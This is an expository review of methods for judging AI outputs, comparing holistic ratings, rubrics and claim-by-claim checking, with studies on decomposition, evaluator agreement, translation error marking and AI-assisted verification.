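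A formula applies the same weights for everyone, but somebody has to choose them, and how the criteria are divided can distort that choice. In experiments that Cho reviews, people gave an attribute more total weight after researchers split it into several, for example when they split the cost of running a car into depreciation and yearly operating costs. A rubric that gives every line equal points has the same effect automatically. If the lines are accuracy, reasoning and clarity, clarity counts for a third of the score. Splitting clarity into grammar, tone and layout raises its share to three-fifths.

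These studies are good evidence for combining scores by formula, but weaker evidence for judging by parts. In the comparisons Dawes has in mind, the person and the formula use the same coded information. An evaluator who reads a whole report may notice things that no criterion covers, and the formula cannot use them. Dawes also says that such formulas work well when a higher score on each item is a good sign whatever the other scores are. The clinic memo does not meet this condition, because its correct prices and error rates are worth little when the conclusion is wrong.

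### When overall ratings do as well or better

If splitting helps because it is less mentally demanding, distraction should hurt holistic ratings more than split ones. *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales* tested this with 303 students, who rated jobs on 17 broad, holistic items and 160 specific ones, with and without an eight-digit number to remember. The results were mixed. Holistic ratings were more stable, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two conditions, compared with 0.66 for the specific items. But memorizing the number reduced agreement between people on the holistic items to 0.33, significantly lower than in any other condition.

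Holistic and decomposed ratings sometimes give different answers. In *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity*, Gibson, Harvey and Harris (2007) compared holistic ratings from the US Department of Labor's job database with ratings they calculated from many specific items, and found that the two matched poorly. They treat this as a problem with the holistic ratings, which also showed low agreement, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which method was wrong.

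The best-known evidence in favor of overall ratings comes from medical education. In a clinical skills examination, candidates move between stations where they might examine an actor playing a patient or perform a procedure. Examiners can tick off each correct action on a checklist or give global ratings of how well the candidate did overall. *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales* (Regehr et al., 1998) found that experts' global ratings of surgical trainees were more consistent from station to station than checklist scores and better reflected how much training the candidates had. Adding a checklist did not improve the global ratings.

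In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999), medical students, trainee doctors and experienced family doctors interviewed actors in an OSCE, an examination of this kind. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores. A likely reason is that a checklist gives points for every question asked, while an experienced doctor may need only a few questions to work out what is wrong.

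A later review was more favorable to checklists. Ilgen and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales in simulation-based assessment*, found that examiners agreed about equally well with either method, though global ratings were more consistent from one station to another. Heineman-Pieper and Lunz, in *Factors that Impact Analytic Skill Ratings*, object that a single global rating mixes up the candidate's ability with the examiner's severity and doesn't show what the examiner based it on. An overall rating may also reflect only part of what the examiner noticed. *Raters' perceptions of rating scales criteria* describes essay markers who paid attention to every aspect of the writing when they marked holistically, but based the score mainly on content and organization.

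Global rating forms often contain several broad scales, such as how well the candidate organized the interview, so they are rubrics of a kind, and the medical comparison is not quite one between parts and wholes. Unlike checklists, these forms require the examiner to judge how well the candidate did something, not just whether it happened. This takes expertise, which may be why the good results come from expert examiners. Yes-or-no criteria for AI outputs could fail in the same way as the checklists, since a report can mention every item without handling any of them well. Developers who train models on such rubrics face the same problem.

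### Criteria first, overall judgment last

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019) propose a compromise, the mediating assessments protocol. Decision makers agree on a short list of criteria in advance. They assess each criterion separately, on its own evidence, and put off any overall judgment until all the assessments are complete. Then they use their judgment to make the final decision, with the assessments in front of them. The delay should weaken the halo effect, and the last step lets them consider anything the list omitted.

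Kahneman had used a similar procedure in the 1950s to redesign the Israeli army's interviews of recruits. As he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), interviewers scored six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and the overall rating did just as well.

An experiment by Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions*, comes close to testing the protocol. In it, 256 people, mostly students, chose candidates for a supervisor's job in a furnishing store from 12 invented CVs. The researchers had written the CVs so that all the applicants seemed equally competent but only some had the right strengths for the job. One group read a job advertisement, and another read a full job description. A third read the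 description, worked through questions about what the job required, and rated each applicant on six criteria. The computer displayed the average of these ratings, but the participants made the final choice themselves.

On a scale from 1 to 3, where random choices would average 2, the three groups' choices scored 2.13, 2.24 and 2.40. Part of the improvement came from effort, since the group with the criteria spent about 19 minutes reading the CVs and the others about 11. The criteria also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had used the same six to define the best applicants. An evaluator who writes her own rubric can't be sure that its criteria are the right ones. The improvement does not seem to have come from the final judgment, since participants who stuck more closely to their own ratings chose slightly better applicants (a correlation of 0.21).

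Other evidence counts more directly against the last step, which resembles the mixed procedure that did worst in Cornelius and Lyness's study. Dawes describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. The features the doctors had coded did predict survival time when Einhorn put them into a statistical formula.

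The number of parts may explain some of the conflict. Kahneman's interviewers had six scores to keep in mind, while Cornelius and Lyness's participants had rated every task in their jobs on 13 scales before they rated the whole. Researchers also disagree about whether the overall score should come first or last. Singer and LeMahieu, in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, recommend that people who mark essays both holistically and by criteria give the holistic score first, to keep the two kinds of score independent. However, starting with an overall impression would seem to invite a halo effect on the criterion scores.

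Meijer and colleagues suggest using an overall judgment more cautiously, by adding it to the formula as one more score. This generally makes decisions neither better nor worse, unless the overall judgment gets a lot of weight, and it makes people feel more in control. Meijer and colleagues expect worse results if people can change the total afterward.

That advice suits hiring, where strength in one area can often make up for weakness in another. It would not work for the clinic memo, because good scores for the figures and the price would outweigh a low overall score, just as the true statements outweigh the bad inference in an average. The last step would help here only if the evaluator could reject the memo outright, and the hiring studies provide little evidence of how often people would use that power well.

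## Cutting an AI output into claims

In claim-level evaluation, the parts come from the output itself, so they can't be chosen in advance the way criteria can. Someone has to split the text into claims before anyone can judge them. A language model often does this, and the evaluator may see only the resulting list.

### How FActScore works

Many later methods follow the pattern of *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI could search the web. Judging whole sentences would have been too crude, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not.

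People cut each biography into atomic claims, starting from a rough cut by InstructGPT. Other people looked up each claim in the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and cost an average of $4 each to evaluate. For a tenth of the data, two people marked the same claims, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of them.

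The score is the supported share. For an output y with n claims,

f(y) = (number of claims that the source supports) / n,

and a system's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. (All three are long out of date.) The clinic memo would score 5/6, or 83%, if its six statements serve as the claims.

Small choices in the procedure can change scores a lot. The published scores count irrelevant claims as unsupported. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score to about 85%, a bigger change than the original gap between PerplexityAI and ChatGPT.

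Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, but the memo does not, because the score would give its price the same weight as its conclusion.

FActScore also measures precision but not recall. Precision is the share of an output's claims that are right, and recall is the share of the information it should contain that it does contain. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but doesn't explain how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. A system can raise its score by writing less or refusing to answer, so they recommend reporting the number of claims and refusals alongside the score.

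An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that had been marked unsupported, they found that the original checkers had mislabeled three. One of the three was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. The newspaper's Wikipedia page mentions this, but Arbore's own page does not.

Accuracy also fell toward the end of the biographies, so an evaluator who runs out of time after the first few claims will probably rate the output too highly.

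### Making each claim understandable alone

"It costs $20" is no use on a list unless the reader knows what "it" is. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small language model to deal with this before it splits anything. For each sentence, the model:

1. decides whether the sentence contains anything that someone could check
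2. rewrites the checkable part so that it makes sense alone
3. notes any relations that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time or comparison
4. splits the result into claims

To work out what a pronoun refers to, the model can use the two sentences on either side and the user's original question. This would be barely enough for the memo's sentence "Two nearby clinics use it." The two sentences before it also begin with "It", and the one after it mentions only "a positive result", so the model would have to find the test in the clinic's question. If the clinic had asked about two tests, the model would have to guess or leave the claim off the list.

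### What a bad cut does

The table shows some ways in which a cut can go wrong, using sentences from the memo.

| Error | Sentence in the memo | Claim on the list | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim dropped | A positive result means that the patient very probably has the disease. | None | The memo's only false statement escapes checking. |
| Claim invented | It costs $20. | The test is cheaper than its rivals. | The evaluator rejects something that the memo never said. |
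| Qualifier lost | It wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. | The test is wrong 10% of the time. | The memo's conclusion looks sound. |
| Pronoun resolved wrongly | Two nearby clinics use it. | Two nearby clinics use a screening test. | The claim is true even if both clinics use a rival test. |
| Compound claim left whole | Two nearby clinics use it. | Two nearby clinics use the test. | The evaluator phones one clinic and accepts the claim for both. |

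The lost qualifier is especially hard to catch because the shorter claim happens to be true. The test gives the wrong result for 10% of healthy patients and 10% of sick ones, so it is wrong 10% of the time overall. About 92% of positive results are wrong, because so few patients have the disease, but an evaluator could easily take the shorter claim to mean that a positive result is right 90% of the time.

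Dropping the claim is also a realistic mistake. Under Magomere and colleagues' guidelines, "Tesla is very successful" is too vague to check. A model that applies the same rule to the memo might discard "very probably has the disease" and leave the evaluator with a list of true statements.

Magomere and colleagues found the last error in the table repeatedly in their own system. The machine judge would accept a claim with several parts after finding evidence for only some of them.

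An invented claim can also make an output look better than it is. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a text with the wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty. If the model that splits the text into claims lists the correct date, the text gets credit for that date despite its error. Similarly, if the model changed "very probably" to "possibly" in the memo's claims, the memo's score would rise from 83% to 100%.

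Cutting too finely causes different problems. In Magomere and colleagues' example of a bad cut, "James was born in 1998" becomes "James was born" and "1998 exists". Both claims are true, but neither gives the year he was born. Trivial claims also inflate the score. Adding six claims such as "The test has a price" to the memo's list would raise the supported share to 11/12, or 92%.

### Measuring the quality of a cut

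Two of the three measures Huang proposes are completeness and correctness. Completeness is how fully the claims together cover the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that follow from that text, whether or not they are true, so a false statement copied faithfully from the text counts as correct.

Semantic entropy measures how little the claims repeat one another. It sorts overlapping claims into groups and calculates

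entropy = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the share of the claims that fall into group i. If the memo's list has six distinct claims, the entropy is ln 6, or about 1.79. If three of the six are paraphrases of one another, it falls to 1.24. An uncut memo has only one claim and an entropy of zero.

None of the measures is enough alone. An uncut text is complete and correct, and a list of unrelated, made-up claims can have high entropy. In Huang's tests, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy, but only 11% of its claims followed from the original text.

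Huang calculates the measures with trained language models, which can also be wrong. The models were right 99% of the time on examples Huang had generated in the same way as the training data, but only 72% and 83% of the time on two standard tests of whether one text follows from another, so they may be less reliable on real AI outputs. A cut that scores well also may not lead to a better final verdict.

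Some researchers have checked cuts by hand. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, told two reasoning models to split AI-written statements into claims, then examined the results for 40 statements. Between 2% and 4% of the claims did not follow from the original statement, and 5% to 8% of the cuts left something out. Eliav and colleagues warn that finer cuts carry a greater risk of both errors. However, a method that produced about 4.5 claims per statement did no worse than the models' own cuts, which averaged about three. (The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.)

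Three members of Magomere and colleagues' team also judged how 25 AI responses had been split into claims, without knowing which method had produced each split. The claims from FActScore's method covered the content well but nearly always included repeats. Each repeated claim takes up the evaluator's time and gives the same fact extra weight in the score.

### How large a claim should be

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that the best size of claim depends on which machine judge checks it. They gave several judges claims that combined different numbers of facts and measured how confident the judges were. With retrieved evidence, one judge was most confident about single facts and another about claims that combined four.

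Lu and colleagues then trained a system to split claims to the size that made a given judge most confident. On claims from PerplexityAI, this raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. On claims from ChatGPT, they report only negligible gains, but some of their figures show large losses. When ChatGPT's claims contained four facts each and the judge had retrieved evidence, the judge's accuracy was 65% with this system, compared with 81% to 89% with the other splitting methods, yet its confidence was slightly higher than with any of them. An evaluator who finds short claims easier to judge may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

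Magomere and colleagues compared methods on six sets of AI-written text. The score in the table is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies supported and unsupported texts.

| Method | Average number of claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |

The VeriScore method extracts only verifiable claims. It closed most of the gap between FActScore and the model trained by Magomere and colleagues. Much of that model's gain over FActScore may therefore come simply from leaving out trivial and repeated claims.

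Methods that cut answers into large claims tended to miss errors. Among long Microsoft Copilot answers that contained unsupported claims, Lu and colleagues' coarser method caught 8%, while Magomere and colleagues' method caught 50%. When an answer is left nearly whole, a search for evidence will probably find support for its true parts and miss the false one. However, the two methods were paired with different machine judges, so the size of the claims may not explain the whole difference.

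These judges were small models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may well handle larger claims. The right claim size probably also varies from person to person. A pharmacist might check a sentence about a drug's dose, timing and side effects at a glance, while a layperson would have to look up each part.

### What people miss when they work from a list

Even an accurate list can affect what an evaluator notices. In a classic study, *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Some participants saw a version with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many out of 100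 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) compares people who saw the full tree with people who saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The first group put 39% of failures under those three branches and 7.8% under "all other problems", so the second group should have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put only 14% there and assigned most of the missing failures to the branches still on the diagram.

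In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

Some of this may have been reasonable, because the shorter tree still included "Other engine problems", and a participant could fairly have counted an ignition fault there. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested this explanation, which they call ambiguity, against two others, availability and credibility. The availability explanation is that people underestimate the missing causes because these don't come to mind. The credibility explanation is that people assume whoever drew the diagram included everything important.

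The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Clearer headings would help with ambiguity, and a warning that the list is incomplete would help with misplaced trust, but neither would help much if the evaluator cannot think of what is missing.

### How naming possibilities makes them seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler give a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people judge the probability of an event as described, so the same event can seem more likely under one description than another. Listing a possibility's specific forms, which psychologists call unpacking, makes it seem more probable, while unpacking the alternative makes the original possibility seem less probable.

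In the theory, each description A has some support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether the clinic memo contains a serious error. She gives "it contains a serious error" a support of 1 and "it is sound" a support of 4, so she puts the chance of an error at 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A colleague then asks whether the memo contains "a wrong figure, an outdated price or a conclusion that does not follow". If these have supports of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which total 2, her estimate rises to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. If the colleague had instead listed the reasons to think the memo sound, and the support for "it is sound" had risen from 4 to 6 as a result, her estimate would have fallen to 1/(1 + 6), or 14%.

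The memo is the same in each case. It contains a serious error, so the list of errors moves her judgment in the right direction here, but the same list would also make her more suspicious of a sound memo. Asking her for the chance that the memo is sound would not reveal the problem, since Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities for two opposing possibilities add up to 100%, as they should.

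They also found the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask how many out of 100 such memos would contain a serious error.

### Giving an evaluator a list

The way a list divides possible errors may affect which ones seem important. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting a branch of a fault tree into two made it seem more important, while adding detail within branches had only small effects. If a list has five lines about wrong figures and one about faulty reasoning, an evaluator may expect the figures to be the problem.

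A list of claims is risky in a different way, because an evaluator may treat anything missing from it as unimportant. Suppose the model that splits the memo into claims leaves out the false-positive rate. The evaluator can still confirm that 1% of patients have the disease and that the test detects 90% of cases, but she no longer has the figure she needs to see that the conclusion is wrong.

Ending the list with the question "Is anything else wrong?" would probably help only a little, because the fault trees already had a branch for "all other problems" and people made too little use of it. It may be better for the evaluator to read the whole output and write down her doubts before she sees the list. The experiments on cars did not test this, and it takes up some of the time that the list was supposed to save. Someone could also compare the list with the original text to find dropped claims,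 but that would not reveal facts that the output itself leaves out.

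## Judging one claim at a time

An evaluator who works through a list of claims answers many small questions instead of one large one. The benefit researchers have studied most is agreement between evaluators, whose scores are closer together when they judge small units.

### Clauses and whole summaries

The main experiment is *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023). It used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, written by people and by AI systems that are long out of date. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words, and the sources were thousands of words long. Evaluators judged faithfulness, meaning whether the source stated or clearly implied everything in the summary.

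For holistic judgment, three evaluators rated each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for the stories and from 0 to 5 for the articles. For claim-level judgment, Krishna and colleagues split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Three evaluators then marked yes or no for whether the source supported each unit, and the summary's score was the share of yes answers. The table gives the typical spread (standard deviation) between evaluators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

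| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause-level scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Articles, with limits on copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods ranked the sources of the summaries in the same order. This is weak evidence that the methods measure the same thing, because each set of summaries had only three sources (two AI systems and people), and two rankings of three items match by chance one time in six.

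Different people used the two methods. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary ratings from an earlier study. The people they hired to judge clauses had to pass a test on spotting planted errors, which three of the nine candidates failed. Some of the closer agreement may therefore come from the choice of evaluators or the rating scale.

### Why averaging narrows the spread

Some of it also comes from arithmetic. If an evaluator says yes to each clause with probability p, independently of the others, the standard error of her score over n clauses is

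√(p(1 − p)/n).

Evaluators who never opened the source and said yes at random 80% of the time would produce scores with a standard deviation of 40 points if each summary had a single clause. With 20 clauses, about as many as a 200-word summary contains, the standard deviation would be √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or 8.9 points. These random scores would be closer together than the whole-summary ratings in the experiment and almost as close as the clause-level scores. With 40 clauses, the standard deviation would fall to 6.3 points.

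The real evaluators' agreement on individual clauses, corrected for chance, was 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for articles, whereas guessing would give about 0. These figures are better evidence of agreement than the spread, because cutting a summary into more pieces doesn't automatically raise them.

Averaging over people has a similar effect. If evaluators' errors are independent, the average of three whole-summary ratings would have a typical spread of 14.0/√3, or 8.1 points, about the same as one person's clause-level score. (For the stories alone it would be 10.7, still well above 6.8.)

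Whole-summary ratings also differ because evaluators weigh the same errors differently. Two evaluators may notice the same two mistakes, but one may rate the summary 70 and the other 85. The clause-level method removes this disagreement by calculating the score for them. This makes their scores easier to compare, even though neither evaluator has found another mistake.

### When evaluators share a mistake

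A narrow spread can't reveal a mistake that every evaluator makes. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben agreed on all ten claims, but both accepted the same four false ones.

Krishna and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate test. They planted errors in 50 clauses from story summaries, by swapping names or negating statements, and left another 50 unchanged. Evaluators working without highlighted hints judged 93% of the clauses correctly. In a similar screening test, freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right and crowd workers only 62%, so the choice of evaluator can matter a great deal even when people judge single clauses. But nobody rated whole summaries containing the planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether judging clauses or whole summaries catches more of them.

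*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) found that machine judges can agree more with each other without their verdicts getting any closer to those of experts. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested five judges from three companies on news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies. They split the rubrics into small criteria and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the five judges, then rewrote those criteria to make them clearer.

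On the news summaries, chance-corrected agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Their correlation with experts' ratings did not detectably change (0.50 before, 0.49 after). On the other two sets, neither measure changed enough to meet the researchers' criteria. Han and Kim suggest that a rewrite may commit all the judges to one reading of a criterion, which may not be the experts' reading.

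They also came across a small example of shared error during preliminary checks. Under one criterion, a reply passes only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Two judges passed a reply that contained nothing but follow-up questions, even though one of them had just explained correctly why it should fail.

The judges were machines, but a team of people could easily do the same thing, for instance by settling disagreements with a clear but wrong rule.

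### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have long asked people to mark individual errors. This differs from working through a list of claims, because evaluators read the translation and decide for themselves what to mark.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-evaluate translations from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly contest for translation systems. The translators marked each error and labeled its type and severity. A major error usually lowered the score by five points and a minor one by one. Other professionals, as well as crowd workers, gave ratings from 0 to 6 without marking errors. The table compares the resulting ranks with the contest's own for six of the ten English-to-German translations: the three by humans and those by the three machine systems that moved most.

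| Translation | Contest's ratings | Crowd workers' plain ratings | Professionals' plain ratings | Professionals' marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Human P was a deliberately free paraphrase. The contest ranked it last, but professionals preferred it to every machine translation, whether or not they marked errors, and the last two columns are nearly identical. For Chinese to English, the contest also ranked a human translation last, and both groups of professionals ranked it second. The professionals who marked errors produced different rankings from the contest, but most of the difference seems to have come from using professionals.

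Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking will be needed as systems get closer in quality. They point to two Chinese-English systems that were 0.04 points apart in the plain ratings but, according to their table, 0.29 points apart in the error scores. However, the two scales have different units. As a share of the gap between the best and worst machine systems, the difference was 29% on one scale and 35% on the other, so this example shows little advantage for error marking.

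A cheaper method combines the two approaches. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), evaluators marked errors as major or minor, without naming the type, and then scored the whole passage from 0 to 100. When 12 systems and a human translation were ranked by these overall scores, 95% of the pairs were in the same order as in an earlier, very thorough round of error marking. A new round of full error marking by specialists also reached 95%. A formula that added up the evaluators' marked errors matched the earlier ranking less well than their overall scores did. This may be partly because a single mistake can affect two separate words, so the evaluator marks it twice and the formula counts it twice.

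WMT has since adopted this method. Its 2026 human evaluation contains 561,481 marked errors in the output of 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

### How many errors people miss

The number of errors evaluators find depends heavily on who they are and how long they look. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated English-Russian translations from the 2024 contest.

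| Evaluators | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Contest's evaluators | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Better-qualified evaluators, same method | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, more detailed method | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

Using the same method, better-qualified people who took longer marked five times as many errors. Asking people to judge small units evidently does not ensure that they look at them carefully.

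The professional translators also scored each passage for accuracy and fluency. The human translation ranked first on the average of these two scores, by less than a tenth of a point, but third on the penalties for marked errors. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machine translations may have become more accurate than the human one but still read less naturally. Both rankings could be right, since they give different weight to fluency.

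Even professionals miss errors the first time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators who reviewed their own earlier marks deleted about a tenth of them and added 30% to 41% more. Separate groups of evaluators agreed more closely after such reviews. Riley and colleagues take this as a sign of better quality, because nobody has a true list of the errors. That inference is reasonable for errors that two groups mark independently, but agreement can't reveal errors that both groups miss.

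The researchers also planted false error marks on words that no evaluator had objected to. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one reviewer left 79%. People who check a list of verdicts may accept some that they would not have reached themselves.

People also disagree about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared the passages that different people marked as errors in the same translations, and the overlap was at most 0.51, where 1 would mean identical marks. Evaluators can therefore rank systems similarly without agreeing on what is wrong with a given sentence. Similar rankings are enough for a contest between systems, but not for someone who has to correct the text or decide whether to rely on it.

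### Comparisons with known truth

Researchers would have to compare claim-level judgment with holistic judgment on the same AI outputs, with known errors, to find out whether claim-level judgment makes people more accurate. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with people.

In the closest experiment, by Yang and colleagues, lawyers judged the quality of legal documents more accurately when they compared whole documents than when they scored them with a rubric. The rubric divided quality into criteria instead of dividing the documents into claims, and accuracy meant matching the level of quality that the researchers had asked a model to produce. When the lawyers scored documents from different levels on a single criterion, the scores were tied about three-quarters of the time, so most criteria did little to separate the levels.

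The holistic verdicts had a weakness too, because lawyers comparing whole documents may have used length as a shortcut. The better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had some lawyers judge new pairs in which the worse document was longer. From the results, they estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that association may be legitimate, since a thorough legal analysis often needs more space.

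*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared the two approaches on answers with known labels, but with machine judges. Every version correctly accepted at least 94% of the supported answers, which left little room for a difference, so the useful comparison was on answers that were unsupported or only partly supported.

An experiment with people would not be hard to design. Krishna and colleagues already had planted errors and both ways of judging, and only needed to have some evaluators judge the altered summaries whole. A good test would include outputs with a wrong name or number as well as outputs like the clinic memo, where the error lies in how the statements fit together, because claim-level judgment might well do better on the first kind and worse on the second.

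### Checking only some of the claims

In the test with planted errors, evaluators took a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about 14 minutes for 20 clauses. Because this is slow, Krishna and colleagues examined what would happen if each evaluator judged only a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 (a 95% interval covering both the stories and the articles).

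The three evaluators each judged a different random half of the clauses, so together they would have covered about seven-eighths of them (1 − 0.5³), while one evaluator working alone would have covered only half. Judging half the clauses increased the spread between evaluators by 30% to 40%, close to the 41% that the standard-error formula predicts when the sample size is halved. On the articles, evaluators who judged 30% or fewer of the clauses agreed less closely than those who rated the whole summary.

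A random sample can give a good estimate of the share of claims that are wrong and still miss the one that matters. If an output has 20 claims and one decisive error, an evaluator who checks 10 at random has a 50% chance of missing it. Checking 15 leaves a 25% chance, and she would have to check 19 to reduce it to 5%.

With more errors, she is much more likely to find at least one. If five of the 20 claims are wrong, the chance that a random 10 contains none of them is

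(15 × 14 × … × 6) / (20 × 19 × … × 11) ≈ 1.6%.

Sampling is therefore good at showing that an output is full of errors, but poor at finding the few errors in an output that is nearly right. Krishna and colleagues give a similar warning, but add that the systems of their time made so many errors that this limitation didn't matter. It matters more as models improve and errors become rarer.

Checking half the claims also saves less than half the time. Evaluators spent nearly two minutes on each of the first five clauses of a summary because they were still getting to know the story. Almost all the evaluators who answered a questionnaire said they needed to read the whole source first.

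If an evaluator has time to check only a few claims, it seems better to choose the ones the conclusion depends on. An evaluator who checks three of the clinic memo's six statements at random will miss the bad inference half the time. If she first asks which statement, if wrong, would change the clinic's decision, she will probably start with the one about what a positive result means and can leave the one about neighboring clinics until last. But she has to read the whole memo to make that choice.

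## Help from an AI during checking

An AI can choose which claims the evaluator should check, so that she doesn't have to work through the whole output first. It can also write questions for her to research, highlight parts of the text, quote evidence, or give its own verdict on each claim. Such help often makes people faster and more confident. Whether they catch more errors depends on what the AI shows them, and some kinds of help make them catch fewer.

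### Questions to research

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions each. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. GPT-4, a 2023 model, answered every question and explained its reasoning. It was right 75% of the time, but the freelancers knew only that it was right more often than not.

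Half the participants also got a list of six sub-questions, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by one word. The sub-questions first asked for the exact meanings of the two differing words, then about the rest of the sentence and other possible translations. All participants researched each question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

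| Participants | Accuracy with sub-questions | Accuracy without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| First wave (67 people) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39 people) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the sub-questions had no effect. Participants' scores were so close together that these results are hard to reconcile with a real benefit of more than about one percentage point.

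Someone who accepted every AI answer without research would have scored 75%, slightly more than the average in either group. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers and averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat them all. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the AI's answers may have moved both good and bad researchers' scores closer to the AI's accuracy.

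The harm in the first wave may also be a fluke. It disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer and no longer had to fill leftover time by checking more of the AI's claims. But several things had changed at once, and the group was smaller.

Recchia and colleagues suggest three reasons why the sub-questions didn't help. They may have distracted people from their own line of thought. The topics may have been too specialized for 20 minutes of guided research. And many of the sub-questions were poor. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to steer a non-expert's research in a useful direction, and only half of those that GPT-4 had labeled high priority.

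Poor questions can't be the whole explanation. For every wrong answer, the experts thought at least one sub-question on the list pointed toward the right answer, but it was mixed in with others that didn't help. Someone who divided 20 minutes equally among six questions would have had little more than three minutes for the useful one.

After doing their research, participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits one's existing beliefs. They suspect that finding support for any of the AI's claims made people more confident in its conclusion. Splitting an answer could make this worse, because a wrong answer usually contains many true claims. An evaluator who checks the clinic memo from top to bottom confirms five statements before she reaches the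 false one.

The sub-questions also seem to have raised doubts about the AI's right answers rather than its wrong ones. The group with sub-questions moved less toward the right answers than the other group did, but just as far toward the wrong ones.

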